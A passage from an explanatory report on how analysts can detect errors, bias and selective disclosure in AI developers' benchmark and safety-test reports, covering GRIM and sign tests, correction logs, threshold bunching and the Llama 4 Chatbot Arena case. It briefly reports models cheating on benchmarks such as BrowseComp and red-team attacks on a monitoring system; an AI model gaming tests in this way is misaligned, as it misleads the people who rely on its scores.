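| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 20% | 2% |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 100% | 13% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 100% | 25% |

Averaging also weakens this check. Developers often run a benchmark several times and publish the mean, which has the same effect as multiplying the number of questions by the number of runs. Eight runs of BrowseComp produce 10,128 answers, enough to make any two-decimal percentage possible.

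A score that is impossible for a single run of a benchmark may be possible as an average of several runs, and an analyst who forgets this will accuse nearly every developer of misreporting. Seven of the eight published GPQA Diamond scores that Epoch AI compared with its own are impossible for a single run of 198 questions. GPT-5's 85.7%, for example, falls between 169 correct answers (85.4%) and 170 (85.9%). Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's 86.4% is possible, with 171 correct answers. But 509 correct answers across three runs would give GPT-5 its 85.7%, and four of Epoch AI's own eight scores are also impossible for a single run. Averaging explains these results far better than widespread fabrication does. An analyst who finds such a score should ask how many runs went into it.

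This simple form of GRIM also doesn't work when a test gives partial credit. HealthBench, the medical test on which OpenAI revised Astra's scores, awards points against a rubric, so its results don't have to correspond to a whole number of correct answers.

### Recomputing one number from others

A reader can recompute many of the figures in a report from the others. In psychology, a program called statcheck does this automatically. Psychologists usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend largely on the sample size) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. The first two numbers determine the third, so a mismatch means that at least one of the three is wrong.

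Statcheck converts an article to plain text, finds results written in the standard format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one. It allows for rounding. For example, a test statistic printed as 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.055, which seems to contradict a printed "p < .05". But the unrounded statistic could have been as high as 2.05, giving a p-value just under 0.05, so statcheck does not flag the result.

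Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran the program on 30,717 articles from eight journals. It extracted 258,105 results from 16,695 of the articles. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one p-value that didn't match the numbers reported with it, and 12.9% had an error large enough to change whether a result was statistically significant. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent, including 1.4% where the error changed whether the result was significant.

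The program also makes mistakes. In 49 articles that researchers had already checked by hand, it read only about two-thirds of the results, and it reported an error rate of 7.2% where the manual check had found 4.3%. Much of the difference arose because the program counted "p = .000" as an error, and some because it failed to detect legitimate adjustments. The rates of serious errors were nearly the same, at 1.0% for the program and 0.9% for the manual check.

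Serious errors were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among the rest (0.97%). Nuijten and colleagues offered three explanations and couldn't choose between them. Some researchers may have rounded p-values down on purpose, as about a fifth of psychologists had admitted doing in an earlier survey. Others may have failed to double-check results they liked. Or errors may have been equally common in both directions, with journals more likely to publish those that made a result look significant.

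For an AI report, the closest equivalent to statcheck is to recompute the margins of error. On GPQA, for example, Epoch AI lists a standard error of 2.2 points for GPT-5's score of 84.5%, but the formula for a single run gives 2.6. All four of Epoch AI's GPQA scores that fail GRIM have standard errors below the single-run figure, while three of the four that pass match it to within a tenth of a point. Averaging over several runs would explain both the GRIM failures and the smaller standard errors, so this check supports an innocent explanation of the failures.

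The remaining step is to compare the published numbers with each other. A headline score may appear in the summary, the results table, a chart label, an appendix and the launch announcement. The analyst lists every appearance with its model version and settings, then recomputes anything derived from the score, such as an average or a claim that a rate has halved. Suppose the developer in the invented biological weapons case had printed 52% in its summary and "114 of 200", which is 57%, in an appendix. One of the two figures must be wrong, but a reader can't tell which.

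Wording should be checked in the same way. In its February corrections to the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic changed "all future models" to "all future frontier models" in its description of an earlier promise to write sabotage risk reports for models more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic said the new wording matches the original commitment in the Opus 4.5 card. The added word narrows the promise, and anyone can check Anthropic's explanation against the older card.

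An analyst who does all these checks should expect to find mistakes. In the psychology study, the journal with the highest share of articles containing an error (57.6%) also had one of the lowest error rates per result, because its articles reported so many results. Long system cards are likely to contain errors for the same reason. The Opus 4.6 card is more than 200 pages long. If a card of that length contains 500 figures and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, it will have five errors on average, and the chance of having none is about one in 150. A critic who reads closely enough can therefore find an error in almost any card, so finding one is weak evidence about the developer.

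### Benford's law

The best-known statistical test for invented numbers comes from accounting, and it is nearly useless on benchmark scores. Benford's law describes how often each digit comes first in many collections of real-world numbers. The share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

which gives 30.1% for the digit 1, 17.6% for 2, and only 4.6% for 9. Cerqueti and Ventura (2026), in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores*, trace the observation to Simon Newcomb, who noticed in 1881 that the early pages of books of logarithms were the most worn.

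Growth is one reason low first digits are more common in real figures. A company whose sales rise by 10% a year takes a little over seven years to go from $100 million to $200 million, and its sales figure begins with a 1 throughout. The same company takes just over one year to go from $900 million to $1 billion, while the figure begins with a 9. People who invent figures tend to spread the first digits more evenly, so too many fives and nines may be a sign of fabrication.

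Amiram, Bozanic and Rouen (2015), in *Financial statement errors*, applied Benford's law to the annual accounts of individual companies. They calculated the share of numbers in each year's accounts that began with each digit, then averaged the gaps between those shares and the ones the law predicts. A larger average meant a worse fit. Simulated errors in revenue made the fit worse. Companies' restated accounts fitted better than the misstated versions, and the measure helped to predict which companies the US securities regulator would later name for material misstatements. Columbia Business School's *Financial Fraud Detection Now as Simple as 1, 2, 3* (2014) promoted the method as harder for managers to get around than existing ones.

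Later work has been much more critical of the measure. *Compared to What?*, a critique in Econ Journal Watch, found that it predicted misstatements less well than either the F-Score, a standard accounting model, or a crude screen on sales growth. *Divergence from Benford's law fails to measure financial statement accuracy* (Cano-Rodríguez, Núñez-Nickel and Licerán-Gutiérrez, 2025) showed that manipulation can raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The score doesn't reflect the size of a misstatement either. Inflating revenue from $200 million to $290 million keeps the same first digit, while a correction from $199 million to $200 million changes it.

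Small samples also make these tests less reliable. Amiram and colleagues reported that 86% of their yearly company accounts did not differ significantly from Benford's law, but each set of accounts contained only about 125 figures on average. Cano-Rodríguez (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, calculated that with 100 figures, someone would have to replace about 39% of them with numbers whose first digits were evenly spread before a standard test could be expected to detect the change. With 500 figures, it would still take about 18%. Rules of thumb can instead flag samples that are almost entirely genuine. A common rule treats an average gap from Benford's law above 0.015 as a failure, but in his simulations the gap averaged 0.0235 for samples of 100 figures that were 99% genuine.

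Benchmark scores usually come in small sets and fall within a fixed range, and Benford's law tends to fail in both cases, as Cerqueti and Ventura note. None of the eight published GPQA scores, for example, begins with 1, 2 or 3, although under Benford's law 60% of scores would. If the law applied, only about one in 1,600 sets of eight scores would have no score beginning with those digits. Yet Epoch AI's own measurements came close to all eight. The scores begin with high digits because the models are good at the test, and first digits will keep changing as models improve. A first-digit check would also fail to detect a developer raising a score from 85.7% to 88.7%, because both numbers begin with 8.

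Benford's law might suit a long table of counts ranging from a handful to several million, such as flagged conversations by country and month. But system cards consist mostly of percentages, so analysts will seldom find it useful.

### A typing slip and an invention can look the same

Suppose a model answers 1,060 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions correctly, and an employee mistypes the score of 83.73% as 83.37%. GRIM detects the error because 1,055 correct answers would give 83.33% and 1,056 would give 83.41%, so no whole number of correct answers gives 83.37%. GRIM would also flag the figure if a manager had made it up without running the test. The published evidence would be identical in both cases, so GRIM can't distinguish the typo from the fabrication.

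An impossible percentage does little to distinguish deliberate misreporting from honest error. On BrowseComp, a percentage invented at random has about an 87% chance of being impossible, and a mistyped one has roughly the same chance, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The ratio falls below 1, favoring honest error, if some liars falsify the count of correct answers instead of inventing a percentage. For example, a manager who adds 40 answers to the true count and divides the new total of 1,100 by 1,266 will publish 86.89%, which passes GRIM.

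Serious scholars also make slips like this. One table in Cano-Rodríguez's paper lists how many figures each of three statistics needs to detect a given amount of contamination. The third statistic's columns repeat numbers from the other two, so a stricter test seems to need a smaller sample. That is impossible, and it conflicts with the upper half of the same table. It looks like a copying error, and it doesn't help the paper's argument.

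If a published number is impossible, something in the developer's account is wrong or missing. It is most useful to ask the developer for the number of correct answers, the number of runs and the rounding rule. A team that ran the test should have all three in its records, and the analyst can check whether they reproduce the published score.

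## Testing whether mistakes lean in the developer's favour

Readers can rarely tell what caused a single wrong figure, but they may be able to when they compare many. Typing and copying errors should make a developer look worse about as often as they make it look better. If nearly all of a developer's errors make it look better, simple carelessness is a less likely explanation.

### The sign test

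The sign test ignores the size of each error and counts only its direction. Suppose n errors have a clear direction and k of them favour the developer. If each error is equally likely to fall either way, the chance of k or more favourable ones is

P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors out of n. Ten errors can fall in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. Ten of those patterns have exactly nine favourable errors and one has all ten, so the probability of nine or more is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. For five out of five it is 1/32, or about 0.031. Four out of four gives 0.063, so at the usual 5% cut-off the test can't flag a developer with fewer than five errors.

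These probabilities are one-sided because they count only patterns that favour the developer, which is reasonable if the analyst predicted that direction before looking. Otherwise the analyst should double the figure. A result of 0.011 means that a fair coin would produce a pattern this lopsided about once in 93 tries, but honest errors may not behave like a fair coin. The result doesn't mean that the company has a 1.1% chance of being honest.

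The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. If one bug inflates four scores, it is one toss of the coin.

### Turning correction logs into data

Some developers list the changes they make to a system card after publishing it, and these logs can supply the errors. For each entry, the analyst records:

- the document, its publication date and the date of the correction
- the old and new text, word for word
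- the cause that the developer gave, and who found the error, if the developer disclosed it
- whether the original text was more or less flattering than the corrected text
- any other entries that have the same cause

To code the direction of an error, the analyst considers whether the original text made the company look better than the corrected text justifies. For test scores, the analyst decides in advance whether a high or low score is flattering. Ideally, two people code the entries separately. They see the two versions in random order, with the company's name removed, and mark the more flattering one without knowing which is the correction. If they disagree, or if the log omits the old figure, the direction is unclear and the analyst excludes the entry from the test.

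The test excludes changes to spelling, formatting, links and credits too. An automatic comparison of two versions will turn up many of these. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), a record from a service that tracks companies' policy documents, counts 251 modified sentences in that card in July 2026, mostly changes to spacing, punctuation and page numbers. The one update in the new change log added instructions for reproducing a BrowseComp result, which doesn't correct an error either. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only entry Anthropic logged corrects the first author's name in a footnote.

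The analyst should also check the log against the document, since a company could change a figure without logging it. This is easy for the Opus 4.6 card because Anthropic's original version and its revision of 10 February 2026 are at separate web addresses.

### Coding Anthropic's logs

Anthropic has published change logs for at least nine system cards since May 2025, and for a risk report and a launch announcement. The table shows the corrections whose direction is reasonably clear.

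| Document | Correction | Statements changed | Did the original flatter Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 card | The model had trained on more ARC-AGI-1 puzzles than stated | 1 | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 card | MMMU-Pro score lowered | 1 | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 card | Humanity's Last Exam score lowered | 1 | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cards | BrowseComp scores lowered | 4 | Yes |
| Mythos Preview risk report | Testers had attacked only part of the monitoring system | 1 | Yes |
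| Opus 4.8 card | "1M token limit" changed to "unlimited token budget" | 1 | Probably |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | Alignment risk changed from "low" to "very low" | 1 | No |
| Sonnet 5 launch post | BrowseComp chart had shown the model doing too badly | 1 | No |

The first entry is the most serious. Anthropic had written that it trained Opus 4.5 only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but it had used a reshuffled mix that also included the public test puzzles. The card's original chart showed scores on that public test set, so readers could have mistaken results on puzzles the model had been trained on for results on new ones. In November 2025 Anthropic corrected the statement and replaced the chart with scores on a semi-private set not used in training.

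Two other entries concern how Anthropic described its tests. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview originally suggested that testers had attacked the company's whole system for monitoring its models. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that they had attacked one key component. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic changed the stated limit on how much text a model could work through in one set of tests from a million tokens (word fragments) to no limit. A score looks more impressive when achieved under a limit, so the original probably flattered Anthropic if the line describes its own model.

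The last two errors were unfavourable to Anthropic. In June 2026 it described the alignment risk from its new models as "low" in the summary of their card but "very low" in the body, and it then corrected the summary. For the Sonnet 5 launch post, Anthropic made a chart using a simpler method than usual, which understated the model's performance. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026) notes that the corrected chart put Sonnet 5 roughly level with the more expensive Opus 4.8.

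Several of the corrected mistakes do not clearly lean for or against the developer. Anthropic fixed wrong numbers for a test with impossible coding tasks in the Claude 4 card, but the log entry omits both the old and new figures and refers readers to a footnote. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic updated the findings of an outside group, Eleos AI Research, without listing the changes in the log. It also removed a quotation that it had attributed to the wrong model, an error that neither helped nor hurt Anthropic.

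The sign test gives what looks like evidence of bias whether or not the analyst includes the launch post, which isn't a system card or risk report. Across all the changed statements, nine of the 11 originals favoured Anthropic (p = 0.033). Leaving out the launch post makes the count nine of ten (p = 0.011).

But five of those nine entries came from better software for detecting model cheating. They are the score on Humanity's Last Exam and the four BrowseComp scores, including the two that Anthropic lowered for Sonnet 4.6. Counting them as a single cause reduces the tally to five of seven with the launch post (p = 0.23) or five of six without it (p = 0.11). Neither is statistically significant. Counting by cause is the better method because the entries aren't independent. Analysts should fix the counting rules in advance, since choosing them after seeing the results could produce almost any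 answer.

### Developers without usable logs

There is much less to count for the other large developers. OpenAI has a change log for GPT-6 Astra's system card, but its HealthBench entry lacks the old scores and so can't be coded. Forlini found the changes to Astra's launch page by comparing archived copies. Automated tracking of OpenAI's older cards has yielded little. ConductAtlas (2026) dates the last substantive update to the GPT-5.5 card to 24 April 2026, and found that a change in August only replaced a link to further reading. ConductAtlas (2026) also reports the same kind of change to the GPT-5 card in July.

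Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) have no known equivalent of Anthropic's logs. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's card for Grok 4 had a "last updated" date but no list of corrections. Meta kept the cards for its Llama models in public code repositories, where anyone can look up the edits but would have to separate corrections from ordinary rewording by hand. For Google and xAI, the analyst has to save each version and compare them.

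A developer that keeps no log of its errors can't fail a test based on such logs. Anthropic could fail it because it disclosed errors that had made it look better, which a company intent on deceiving readers would have been less likely to do. If critics treat a log whose errors mostly favour the developer as proof of bias, other developers will have a good reason not to keep one.

A fairer sample would come from an outsider checking every company for discrepancies in the same way. Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA scores comes close. Seven of the eight developers had published their own scores, and six of those scores were higher than Epoch AI's. A one-sided sign test gives p = 0.063, just short of significance at the 5% level. Such a lean also has an innocent explanation, since developers know better than outsiders how to get the best results from their own models.

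### Why honest errors can lean one way

Contamination almost always raises a score, so a leak the developer fails to notice will produce an error in its favour. Missed cheating has the same effect, so when Anthropic improved its detection software, any additional cheating it found could only lower the scores. Those five corrections would have lowered scores however honest the staff were, so their direction is no evidence about motive. Of the other six errors, four favoured Anthropic. If errors were equally likely to go either way, at least four of six would favour it 34% of the time.

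Broken test software usually lowers a model's score. If a program crashes, cuts the model off too early or rejects a correct answer in an unusual format, the model loses marks it deserved. Some faults award undeserved marks, such as a marking program that accepts vague answers, but there are fewer ways for this to happen. Lost marks hurt the developer on a coding benchmark, but on a test of weapons knowledge they can make a dangerous model look safe.

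Analysts should test benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests separately for errors that favour the developer. Ordinary software faults should lower scores on both. If a developer's errors raise its benchmark scores and lower its scores on dangerous-capability tests, such faults can't explain the whole pattern.

Selective checking could explain a lean in the developer's favour. Suppose a team makes 100 errors, 50 that help the company and 50 that hurt it. The engineers look for a bug when a score is disappointing, and they catch 40 of the 50 errors that hurt the company. They are less suspicious of pleasing scores, and catch only 20 of the 50 errors that help it. The company then publishes 40 errors, of which 30, or 75%, are in its favour, even though no one has lied and everyone may believe the results. Nuijten and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why errors were more common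 among the significant results in psychology papers.

This kind of checking is motivated reasoning, so it isn't wholly innocent. But it differs from inventing a score, and the sign test can't distinguish the two.

The speed of corrections might show whether a developer is quicker to fix errors that make its models look worse. Anthropic's correction to the Sonnet 5 chart, which had undersold the model, is dated the day of the launch, while the inflated BrowseComp scores for Opus 4.6 stood for about a month. This gap could reflect how hard each error was to find, because Anthropic needed new software to find the inflated scores, whereas staff could spot the wrong chart by comparing it with the system card. The summary that overstated the alignment risk of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also made the models look worse, yet it went uncorrected for 16 days.

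The analyst can allow for an honest lean by replacing the fair coin with a weighted one. If honest errors favour the developer with probability q, the chance of nine or more favourable errors out of ten is

10q⁹(1 − q) + q¹⁰.

This gives 0.011 when q is 50%, 0.24 when q is 75%, as in the example of selective checking, and 0.38 when q is 80%. A result that looks damning under an even split is unremarkable at these higher values. No one appears to have measured q for AI developers, so any single value is a guess. The analyst can instead report how high q would have to be for the pattern to stop being statistically significant. For nine out of ten, that threshold is about 61% at the 5% level, which is only a mild lean.

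A strong lean is still a good reason to ask the developer how it checks favourable results. If the developer can show it ran the same checks on every score, selective checking becomes a less likely explanation. The analyst can then look more closely at the remaining errors.

### Bunching on the safe side of a threshold

Published scores can show a suspicious pattern even when no one has identified a specific error. If a rule penalises results on one side of a threshold, people who distort their results will often change them just enough to avoid the penalty. Their results then cluster just on the safe side of the threshold, leaving a gap just on the other side.

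David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev looked for this pattern in the accounts of US companies in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (1997). Their line was zero, which separates a profit from a loss. They divided each company's annual earnings by its stock market value at the start of the year, sorted the results into narrow bands and counted the companies in each.

If nobody manipulates earnings, the number of companies should change smoothly from one earnings band to the next, so the expected count for a band is about the average of the counts on either side. Suppose the band just below zero contains 60 companies and its neighbours contain 100 and 120. The expected count is 110, so the band is 50 companies short. If the whole sample is large, the standard error of that shortfall is about √(60 + (100 + 120)/4), or 10.7, so the shortfall is about 4.7 standard errors.

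Burgstahler and Dichev found that companies reported unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. They estimated that 30% to 44% of the companies that would have reported a small loss had managed their earnings to report a profit. They found a weaker pattern for year-on-year changes in earnings, and estimated that 8% to 12% of companies facing a small fall had turned it into a rise.

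Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton objected in *Earnings Management?* (2005) that the method itself could create the gap, because it divides earnings by market value, and investors value loss-making and profitable companies differently. Suppose one company loses $1 million and has a market value of $50 million, while another earns $1 million and has a market value of $200 million. Dividing by market value turns the loss into −2% and the profit into 0.5%, so the loss moves out of the band next to zero while the profit stays close to it. Durtschi and Easton found no comparable gap in earnings per share when they did not divide by price. They also argued that the way researchers selected companies contributed to the gap.

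Their objection shows that a gap in a chart isn't enough to establish manipulation, though division by market value probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson reported in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared* (2015) that the break at zero vanished soon after the United States tightened its accounting laws in 2002. If division by market value were the only cause, there would be no obvious reason for the break to vanish then.

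Even real bunching may be legitimate. A company can avoid a small loss by cutting its travel budget, which changes its profit without misreporting it. An AI developer might likewise remove dangerous material from a model's training data until the model scores below a threshold. Scores would then bunch just under the threshold because developers had made their models safer to meet it.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

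Measuring the same thing again removes the need to guess what honest results would look like. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan did this in Gujarat, India, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required certain industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so the auditor had a reason to please the plant.

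The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 for a new system, in which:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plants no longer controlled their income.
3. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

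The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Technical staff also took independent measurements at some of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with real pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, many reported readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Across the regulated pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution.

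This is much stronger evidence than the earnings study offers. Pollution varies from day to day, so an auditor's reading and a later check will often differ, but that variation shouldn't consistently favour the plants. Because the researchers assigned plants at random, the new rules are also the best explanation for why reporting improved. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, because the auditors faced all three together. A false reading also doesn't show exactly what an auditor knew. Some may have measured the pollution and changed the number, while others may have written down a plausible figure without measuring.

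AI developers have even more control over their results than the Gujarat plants had. They usually run the tests themselves, and when they use outside testers, they normally decide whom to invite and how much access to give.

### Why the bunching test doesn't yet work on AI

To look for bunching in AI safety scores, an analyst would need many models with scores close to a numerical threshold. The developers would have to fix that threshold before testing, use the same test and report exact scores, including for models they didn't release.

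The first obstacle is the small number of models. Suppose honest scores near the threshold would fall evenly on both sides, but shading the results puts 70% of them on the safe side. The analyst would need nearly 40 such scores for an 80% chance of detecting the lean at the 5% significance level. The nine Anthropic cards with logs span just over a year, and few of the models would have scored near any one threshold. Pooling scores from several companies would enlarge the sample, but their tests and thresholds differ.

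Thresholds also change, as Anthropic's did for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic believes its earlier arguments that models fell below the old threshold would also hold for the new one. Even so, an analyst can't put results from before and after the change on one scale, because neither version of the threshold is a number.

The greatest difficulty is that developers increasingly rely on judgement. Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out that a model could replace a junior AI researcher. It reported that Opus 4.5 had "just barely reached" those scores, but concluded that the model was still below the real threshold, partly because none of 18 employees who used it heavily thought it could fully do the job. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and another survey.

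A suspicious reader could think Anthropic moved to softer evidence as soon as the hard evidence became inconvenient. But a company understating its benchmark scores to stay under the line would have reported that Opus 4.5 fell just short, and Anthropic reported that it had reached the line. Anthropic also used the highest score from any version of the model it had tested, which makes crossing more likely. But the incentive to understate the score may have been weak, because crossing the line didn't automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to write reports on sabotage risk for more capable models, so that its compliance would no longer depend on this judgement.

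We can't measure whether judgements bunch near a threshold unless they are expressed as numbers. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called its decision that the model fell below the threshold for novel weapons "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". That admission is useful, but it doesn't show how close the model came to the threshold. The card's two ratings of alignment risk, "low" and "very low", are no easier to place on a scale.

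Repeat measurements are more promising because they need far fewer models. A regulator could pick some of a developer's dangerous-capability tests at random, without telling the developer in advance which ones, and have an independent team rerun them on the same version of the model with its safeguards off. The regulator could then compare each new score with the published one. A single gap as large as the one in the invented weapons test would be enough to raise questions, so the regulator wouldn't have to wait for results from 40 models.

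## Finding results that were left out

Rerunning a test can only check a score that the developer published. To detect selective disclosure, the analyst has to look for missing results.

### The best of many scores

Suppose a developer trains several equally good versions of a model, tests each one and publishes the highest score. Every score reflects ability plus some luck, and the highest usually belongs to a version that was lucky. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, a single score has a 2.3% chance of landing two or more standard deviations above the mean. With 27 scores, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or 46%. On average, the best of N scores lies above the mean by

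N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx

standard deviations, where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that one score falls below x. For 27 scores this comes to about 2.0.

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now called Arena, shows roughly how much that matters. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of the votes. If a model wins about half of n votes, the standard error of its score is roughly 347/√n points. For the 1,000 votes that Arena requires before it lists a model, the standard error is 11 points, rounded to 10 in the table.

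| Equally good versions tested | Average lead of the best score (standard deviations) | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

The lead grows slowly, so five versions already give a developer more than half of what 50 would.

Part of the best version's lead may be real, because the versions themselves may differ. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck adds a standard deviation of 10 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4, and the best of 27 averages about 45 points above a typical version. About 36 of those points are real and would remain on a second test, while the other nine are luck.

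On a dangerous-capability test, a developer would pick the lowest score instead. The hypothetical weapons test has a threshold of 60%. If a model's true success rate is exactly 60%, the standard error on 200 questions is 3.5 points. A developer that tried 27 fresh sets of 200 questions and published only the lowest result would report about 53% on average.

### The study of Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Chatbot Arena of letting a few large developers select their scores in this way. Their data covered 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 live comparisons in early 2025 and the models' answers about their identity. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and ten from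 Google over three months. Arena's separate leaderboard for images had 16 more from Meta. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

The researchers then simulated the benefit. In their main text, the best of 20 versions scores about 50 points more than a single version would, but their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from only 10 versions. The two figures can't both describe the same simulation, because the best of 20 must on average beat the best of 10. By the formula above, the 50-point gain requires a standard deviation of 27 points, and the 100-point gain requires 65. Luck over 1,000 votes produces a standard deviation of only about 11 points, so either gain would require versions that truly differ in quality.

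"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes a test of multiple entries on the live Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Two identical copies of a small model, entered without telling the organisers, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the researchers chose the spread in the simulation arbitrarily, and that testing 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. It also says that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, that any developer could test as many versions as the system had room for, and that LMArena had published this policy in March 2024.

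The arithmetic mostly supports the organisers' estimate of the size of the effect. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal versions would gain about 14, close to their figure. The gap between the identical copies is only 1.1 standard errors, which is ordinary noise. But a developer that can choose between two noisy scores will benefit from the noise, in this case by four places.

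LMArena also argued that the advantage fades as new visitors vote on the released model. That helps people who check the leaderboard months later, but not those who read the score in a launch announcement. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, complained that LMArena's first public replies had not addressed cherry-picking. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025), he asked LMArena to publish how many versions each developer had tried and how the rejected ones had scored.

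The critics had an interest too. The lead authors worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed that they began the study because they felt Arena showed one of those models too rarely. Their co-authors came from several universities and a non-profit institute. LMArena pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. It did not dispute the count of 27 for Meta, the finding that matters most for judging Llama 4.

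The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still lets developers test several versions of a model privately, withdraw them and receive the results in confidence. Arena now marks a score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough fresh votes. An analyst can save the preliminary score and compare it with the later one. A 20-point drop for one model could easily be chance, but if a developer's scores dropped after launch in release after release, the likely cause would be selection of the best-scoring versions.

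### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), presented Maverick as the best model in its class and better than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks. It also gave a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, enough for second place, for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. The public could not download that version, just as customers could not get the version of o3 behind OpenAI's headline FrontierMath score.

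Researchers soon noticed the difference. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*, Meta described the experimental version in fine print as "optimized for conversationality". Two days after the launch, the organisers said Meta should have made this clearer and publicly released more than 2,000 comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. The experimental model fell from second place to fifth when the leaderboard adjusted for style. A week after the launch, the version of Maverick that Meta had released ranked 32nd.

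Tuning the model to please voters explains its drop of 30 places better than luck among 27 versions does, and Meta said openly that it had done some such tuning. In Cohere's experiment, a difference of 17 points covered four places. Scores may be closer together near the top, but 20 points of luck would not normally move a model 30 places.

Meta also faced a more serious charge, that it had trained the models on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, replied that this was "simply not true". He said users were seeing uneven quality because the services hosting the models needed several days to get their software working properly. A Meta spokesperson said of the leaderboard entry that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants".

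Al-Dahle's technical explanation was plausible for some of the poor results. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had been marking correct answers wrong because of their wording. Once it accepted answers such as "The best answer is A", Scout's overall score rose from 36 to 43, though Maverick's rose only from 49 to 50. Epoch AI's GPQA score for Maverick was also consistent with Meta's. None of this explains the leaderboard result, because Meta had entered a different model there.

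The leaderboard's rules didn't expressly forbid this. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. A company trying to hide the switch completely would not have done that.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Heikkilä's *Computer scientist Yann LeCun* also paraphrases him as saying that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

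LeCun's statement makes an innocent mix-up between versions less likely, but Meta's own launch post had already made that explanation hard to believe. His statement isn't evidence for or against the charge of training on test questions, since he isn't reported to have addressed it. It also doesn't identify who chose the leaderboard version or what they expected readers to think.

LeCun wasn't in a good position to know, either. Blockchain News' *Yann LeCun clarifies role in Llama AI models*, citing his November 2025 post, reports that a separate product group built Llama 2 to Llama 4. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* adds that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also starting a company based on a rival approach and had fallen out with Meta's leadership over language models. His account is useful as a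 senior colleague's view, but an engineer who had prepared the leaderboard entry would be a much better witness.

Selective disclosure fits the public record best. The score of 1417 was real, and Meta labelled it, but used it to promote a product that could not match it. Meta published no leaderboard score for the downloadable Maverick, and readers could not know whether Meta had one.

### When silence means bad news

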